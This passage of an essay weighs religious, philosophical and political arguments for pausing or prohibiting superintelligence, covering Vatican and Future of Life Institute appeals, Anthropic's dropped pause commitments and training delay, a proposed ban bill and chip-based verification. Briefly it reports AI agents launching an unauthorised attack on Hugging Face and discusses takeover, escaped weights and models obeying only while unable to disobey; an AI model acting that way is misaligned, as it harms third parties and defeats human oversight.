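A company that could start training a larger model today, but waits, is practising non-power in Ellul's sense for as long as it waits. People who renounce superintelligence are not practising non-power, because nobody can build a superintelligence yet. They are more like the biologists who renounced mirror bacteria before anyone could make them.

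### Appeals for a prohibition

The Vatican-sponsored World Meeting on Human Fraternity held a round table on AI on 12 September 2025, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025). One participant describes in LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025) how he or she drafted a document in the Vatican with Paolo Benanti, the priest who later criticised Thiel's lectures, and other experts.

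*Fraternity in the age of AI* is an appeal to Pope Leo and the world's leaders, not part of the pope's teaching. It asks governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "clear and broad public consent". It also calls for a binding treaty, an oversight body with enforcement powers, and a right to live free of AI.

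Benanti gave his own reasons in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, where he called it a moral imperative that AI remain a tool and never become a master. He wanted scientists and citizens to "break the spell of technological inevitability". He also argued that wisdom and moral reasoning belong to the soul, which no algorithm can have. This gives Christians a good reason not to revere a machine, but it does little to show that nobody should build one. A program might still plan a war better than any general, and its lack of a soul would not make it safer.

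On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a shorter text with nearly the same conditions. Its signers want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which they define as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They say governments should not lift the prohibition before there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the institute's newsletter.

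Benanti signed, and so did two American evangelical leaders, Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. Neither objects to AI as such. Kim wants people to "harness this amazing technology". Moore wants them to develop powerful tools for curing disease quickly, but he calls superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary.

The signers disagree about what the statement calls for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The text supports both readings, because the prohibition would apply everywhere but would end once people had met its conditions. If no one could meet them, it would last indefinitely.

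Kim and Moore also joined Jewish and Christian leaders who met in Rome that week. Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes their joint statement, in which they drew a "collective moral red line" at developing superintelligence before people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted. The signers, who included Rabbi David Bashevkin and the Israeli writer Micah Goodman, also credited human beings with a "capacity to co-create with the Divine", so they evidently saw no conflict between Hefner's view of human beings and refusing to create one particular thing.

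Leaders from eleven other religions, including Islam, Buddhism and Hinduism, signed a milder appeal, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, in Hiroshima, as Benanti recounts in the Financial Times' *How the Catholic Church views AI*. The signatories ask developers for transparency, fairness and privacy, among other things. They do not ask developers to leave any system unbuilt, so the Rome Call cannot fairly be cited as an agreement among the world's religions to support a pause.

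### Pope Leo since the encyclical

When Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026, he compared AI to nuclear energy and repeated that it "needs to be disarmed". *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be ‘disarmed’* (Mares, 2026) reports that he added that disarming was not enough and that "we must build". Campaigners put more emphasis on disarming. The next day, PauseAI's *Let’s disarm AI, says Pope Leo* asked readers to demand a pause from their governments, though Leo had not made that request.

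Pope Leo XIV came closest to the subject on 28 September, on a flight home from France. Early that month Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. A journalist asked the pope whether he worried about this. Mares (2026) reports in *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* that he said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. President Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". Winfield reports in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’* that Leo said the concerns were not fake news and wanted political leaders and AI companies to sit down together.

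The journalists had asked Leo what the United States and China should do, and he did not tell either country to pause. Two Catholic specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Christian, 2026) went a little further that month, saying that the industry's own calls for a slowdown were worth heeding.

On 30 October Leo addressed a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life had organised with the Future of Life Institute. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* lists Russell and the institute's chairman, Max Tegmark, among those present. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, denied the inevitability claim, saying that AI's future is not predetermined. In the English text in Marcus (2026), *Report from the Vatican*, he tells people to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject its applications".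 He also said that he would place less value on an extremely powerful system whose effects nobody can properly predict or control than on a dependable one that serves people.

The comparison is the closest he has come to arguing against superintelligence, but he spoke of rejecting applications of AI, not of leaving more powerful systems undeveloped. He thought the most urgent need was for international institutions that could put known principles into practice. A pause would also need such institutions, so his position is compatible with one, though he did not call for it.

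### Believers who would carry on

Several religious writers think a pause is pointless. In *Faith Before Technology*, published in First Things, a participant in one of the magazine's retreats predicts that "the AI genie will not be put back into the bottle" and recommends that believers disconnect from their machines for part of every day. The same essay quotes Oppenheimer on what is "technically sweet" and concludes that engineers should not have the final say on how society uses technology. But if nobody can stop the engineers, society has little left to decide.

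Joanna Shields, a British technology executive and former minister, said in her Vatican speech *Putting Humanity First in the AI Era* that shutting AI down is "neither possible nor plausible" and that people of faith should engage with its builders. But few people are calling for a shutdown. Kim and Moore want to keep existing AI and leave something else unbuilt.

Others want believers to take part. In Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?*, Steele Billings, the president of the Christian technology company Gloo AI, says that Christians must not just watch. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints helped create a tool that tests whether AI models are biased against religion, according to the Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025). A believer could take part in these ways and still support a prohibition on superintelligence. Thiel's fear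 that safety will be used to justify tyranny is a more direct objection, because it would count against a prohibition even if one were possible.

### Experiments on people who never agreed

Ramsey's argument against cloning applies to frontier AI only if developers are exposing outsiders to serious danger without their consent and have no safer way to learn what they want to know.

Developers have already imposed some risk on outsiders. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* reports that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) launched an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face had not volunteered to bear that risk. But a break-in at a company is a far smaller injury than the ones Ramsey had in mind, and courts already have ways to deal with it. The danger that would justify a prohibition comes from systems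 that do not exist yet.

It is easier to argue that no safer route exists. The signers of the October statement want scientists to agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it. If only experience with a superintelligence could show whether it is safe, by Ramsey's reasoning nobody may seek that experience, and the prohibition would never end. Developers reply that they can learn from weaker systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully people train it and "how well we can look inside it".

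Studying weaker AI systems to learn about stronger ones resembles the suggestion that researchers could learn about cloning from animals, and has a similar weakness, since a weak system may obey only because it could not get away with disobeying. Studying weaker systems is still much better than guessing, so Ramsey's argument supports slow, careful steps more than it supports taking none.

Nobody could ask eight billion people for their consent one by one, so the campaigners ask for public consent. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute was campaigning for that answer, and Americans cannot consent for anyone else. Still, requiring public consent is a sensible weakening of Ramsey's rule, because a strict version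 would forbid a town to build a power station if one person downwind objected.

### A stake that includes everyone

Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity requires a credible forecast of total loss, though not an exact probability. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and there is no record of past superintelligences to check it against. But he gave a high number even though he works for Anthropic, which would profit if people thought its products were safe. Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for candour, so its interests do not all favour a low estimate. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Hubinger considers current models low-risk.

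Amodei rejects the picture of building AI as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the size of the danger depends on the choices of developers and governments. He is right that care can change the odds. But the people who would die in a catastrophe are mostly not the people making those choices, and one careful company can't control a careless rival. If more care lowers the risk but takes time, his point is also an argument for going more slowly.

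Amodei and his critics differ most over how much time is needed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work. Because the American lead over China is far shorter than that, he thinks the two countries would also need to reach an agreement. In his reading, Amodei seems to believe that the United States could manage it by slowing down at home.

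Jonas's exception for a stake that is already in danger is relevant here, because Amodei argues that if the democracies stop, authoritarian states will build AI first. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the present leaders race, 6 per cent if they slow down together with their rivals, and 12 per cent if they stop alone and a less careful developer takes over. Under Jonas's rule they should slow down together, but if they cannot get an agreement, they should not stop alone. If the chance were 8 per cent when they stopped alone, perhaps because the remaining developers would be much slower, the rule would favour stopping alone over racing. Each side therefore has to show that its choice carries the lower chance of catastrophe, and neither has done so.

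### Who would be the Conditioners?

Lewis feared planners who would decide what sort of conscience other people should have. AI developers already do something similar to their models by training them to have certain values, and many people ask those models for advice. In a passage of his encyclical that PauseAI quotes, Leo wrote that making AI more moral does not solve the problem if only a handful of people decide what counts as moral. In August 2026, he warned of "economic colonialism" and of algorithms exercising "a subtle form of domination" over who gets seen and heard, according to *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026).

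The argument justifies leaving superintelligence unbuilt only if it is also true that a small group could use the system on everyone else and that later generations could not undo the result. Neither is true of present models. Several companies compete, users can change supplier, and developers retrain their models every few months. A superintelligence that obeyed one company or one government might end all three, since its owner could use it to stop anyone from building another.

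But this fear and the fear of extinction rest on different assumptions. A system gives its owners power over other people only if it does what they want, whereas extinction scenarios usually involve a system that does not. The actor Stephen Fry told the Future of Life Institute that superintelligence would be a power "we could neither understand nor control", and if he is right, a tyrant would have little use for it. Both fears can still support the case for restraint, because nobody knows beforehand which kind of system they would get. Solving the control problem would make the question of who owns the system more urgent.

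Restraint can concentrate power too. A pause might preserve the lead of the companies that are ahead when it starts, and the officials who enforce it could favour some laboratories over others. The September appeal seems to address part of this danger, since it calls for both a strong oversight body and a ban on monopolising the benefits.

### Models that people can copy

Joy wanted people to relinquish technologies that copy themselves, are cheap to use and have no timely defence. A trained AI model partly fits this description. It is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals the file can copy it and run it on suitable computers. Once several people have copies, nobody can recall them. Winfield reports Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. This is close to Joy's fear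 that "one bot can become many".

Training a frontier model requires huge numbers of specialised chips, whereas Joy expected small groups to manage with knowledge alone. Running many copies also takes a lot of hardware, which puts some limit on how fast a stolen or escaped model could multiply. Building frontier AI is therefore more like building a nuclear weapon, although a finished model can be copied more like a virus. Controls on building have a chance of working, but only before the weights get out.

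Joy's requirement that no defence be ready in time is the hardest to judge. People can use AI to find and repair the flaws that an attacking system would exploit. The pope mentioned a report that the chipmaker Nvidia had found a way to put guardrails into AI, though he also noted that the company's head opposes government limits. But defenders have to protect every important system, because an attacker needs only one way in. Relinquishment is most persuasive for full recursive self-improvement, because the systems would change faster than people could test defences against them.

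### What sick people would lose

A pause would also harm people by delaying cures. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself has survived cancer. His company would profit from such cures, but that does not make his forecast wrong, and anyone who wants to slow AI down has to weigh that forecast.

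Moore answers that people can have the cures without the superintelligence. A good example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists around the world use it, and two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It does one job, and no proposed ban on superintelligence would cover it. But choosing which protein to study, designing the trial and making sense of a surprising result take general ability. If general systems turn out to be much better at this than specialised ones, refusing them would mean that people die who could have been saved. New drugs would still need years of trials in patients, so the benefits of faster discovery would be delayed.

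A rough calculation shows what is at stake. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would soon prevent a third of those deaths, and that a pause delays this benefit by exactly its own length:

- lives lost through a one-year pause: 20 million
- people alive now: about 8.2 billion
- reduction in extinction risk that would save as many: 20 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.24 percentage points

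If Hubinger's 10 per cent is right, a one-year pause would be worth the lives lost if it removed at least a fortieth or so of the risk. A ten-year pause would lead to 200 million deaths and would have to remove about 2.4 percentage points, or a quarter of the risk. This calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strongly favour waiting. It also assumes that the pause reduces the risk. If nobody works on safety during the pause, or if the pause hands the lead to someone reckless, patients would die without any reduction in risk.

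The total also doesn't show who bears the risk. A woman of seventy with cancer might reasonably accept a small risk to everyone for a cure next year, but her granddaughter has decades to lose. The argument from omission gives the grandmother a real claim, but her need does not entitle others to endanger people for her sake, just as Foot's rescuers may not drive over someone in their way.

### What the companies have done

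The companies acknowledge the danger. *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (Christian Heritage News, 2026), a reprint of a CBN News story, reports that the heads of three competing firms agreed in September 2026 that the industry was moving too fast. The companies have two main reasons for building anyway, and Amodei gives both in his September essay. He argues that holding back would either deprive people of the benefits of AI or leave it to authoritarian states, though he also thinks it reckless to build too quickly. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a careful company can succeed, so that its rivals will compete on safety.

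The first reason is the argument from omission. The second is a version of "someone else will", so Glover's question about whether a newcomer takes an existing place or adds one applies to it. Anthropic's founders added a laboratory in 2021 rather than replacing one. It trains frontier models and gives its rivals a reason to hurry, though it may also have made them more careful. Nobody can measure which effect is larger, but a company that justifies itself by its good influence has to show that this influence outweighs the acceleration.

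Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded at the launch of the encyclical that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence developers. He said that "we need informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing", as quoted in the USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026).

Such critics had a case. From 2023 Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause on its own. Anthropic could release itself because it had made the promise to itself, unlike an Amish farmer, who promises at baptism to keep the Ordnung and is still bound by it when a neighbour buys a tractor. Anthropic could say that keeping the promise alone would only have let less careful firms take the lead. That may be true, but rivals were no less of a problem in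 2023, and a promise that lapses once keeping it becomes difficult gives nobody else a reason to hold back.

Nine months later, Anthropic did hold back for a while. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment (making a model's aims match what people intend) and better security for its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable.

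Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The effect is probably so much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors do not stop. Judged by its results, then, the delay hardly matters. Ellul would have thought this the wrong measure, but he would also have noticed that the company plans to go ahead with the training in January. The best practical argument for the delay is that losing part of a short lead by choice gives rivals some evidence that Anthropic means what it says about danger.

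Amodei wants Congress to act and does not want to take restraint much further without legislation. He has written that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for legislation, which include outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies with the access of an employee, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If a speed limit did prevent that, developers would be forgoing a capability, which the six-week delay does not require.

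On 18 November, twelve days before the announcement, the Center for AI Safety had organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers complained that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the commitments it had dropped. More than a thousand people signed within a week, from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The signatories therefore widely agreed that Anthropic's words and conduct conflict, but not on which of them it should change.

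### A law against superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) attacks it for covering systems people already use. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

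| Act | Declines a capability, or delays it? | Alone or together? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause commitments, dropped in February 2026 | Delay until safeguards were ready | Alone |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Delay of at least six weeks | Alone |
| Amodei's proposed speed limit | Declines full recursive self-improvement while the limit lasts | Together within the United States |
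| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Declines superintelligence and its precursors; pauses other advanced work | Together within the United States, alone among states |
| October 2025 statement | Declines superintelligence until its conditions are met | Together, everywhere |

A national law would let each American company hold back, knowing that the others had to do the same, but it would not directly restrain China. Even Lifland, a severe critic of Anthropic's delay, does not recommend that the United States hold back alone indefinitely. He would have it pause at once, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard for an agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have it resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

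### Drawing and checking the line

Earlier technologies were easier to refuse in some ways. Hardly anyone wanted a cloned child, and the United States still had nuclear weapons when it gave up anthrax weapons. Companies and governments badly want better AI for profit, science and war. Trump often warns that the United States must stay ahead of China.

The incentive to race depends on what people think they would win. A government has strong reasons to want an AI that it controls and that can outthink its enemies, but very little reason to want one that nobody can control. Leaders who think the fears of losing control are a hoax face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever rivals do. For leaders who share those fears, the race is closer to a stag hunt, in which holding back is the best choice if rivals do too. Evidence about whether developers can control these systems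 could therefore change the incentives as well as the ethical case for restraint, which is a reason to publish it.

Frontier AI is also harder to give up because it has so many uses. Austria could forgo one power station and burn coal instead, but no single substitute can write software, read scans and plan experiments. The campaigners propose keeping present systems and specialised tools, and giving up only systems that go beyond them. That would sacrifice much less, but someone would have to define the limit.

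A doctor knows whether she has implanted a cloned embryo, but developers may not know that a model outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks until they have trained and tested it, and by then the prohibited system exists. Legislators can ban systems with less advanced capabilities, as Sanders and Casar did with their precursor traits, but then they risk banning useful systems that threaten nobody. Or they can limit the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Limiting how fast AI improves itself has a similar problem, since a company's AI may write most of the company's code long before anyone can say that people no longer take part in the research.

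People can still draw a line. Legislators set speed limits and drinking ages without believing that anything changes at exactly those points. An imprecise rule can work if people review it regularly and if erring on the side of caution does little harm. With frontier AI, the harm might not be small, because patients who could benefit from it would have to wait.

The biological weapons treaty never gave countries an adequate way to check on their rivals, and AI may be easier to control than germs in this respect. A laboratory that grows anthrax can fit inside a drug factory, but the largest data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, which makes them hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. An inspectorate could count chips as they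 left the factory, register the places that use many of them, and look for training runs above an agreed size. Such a body would fit Leo's call for shared standards and independent oversight, but Thiel's warning about tyranny would also apply to it.

Hardware gives governments some control over frontier AI, but that control may weaken. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a limit that stops a dangerous system this year might allow an equally dangerous one in a few years. Inspectors can see that a data centre is busy more easily than they can tell whether it is answering customers' questions or improving a model. China is also working hard to make its own advanced chips. These are good reasons to negotiate early, while few factories make advanced chips and before anyone has built a dangerous system whose weights would be worth stealing.
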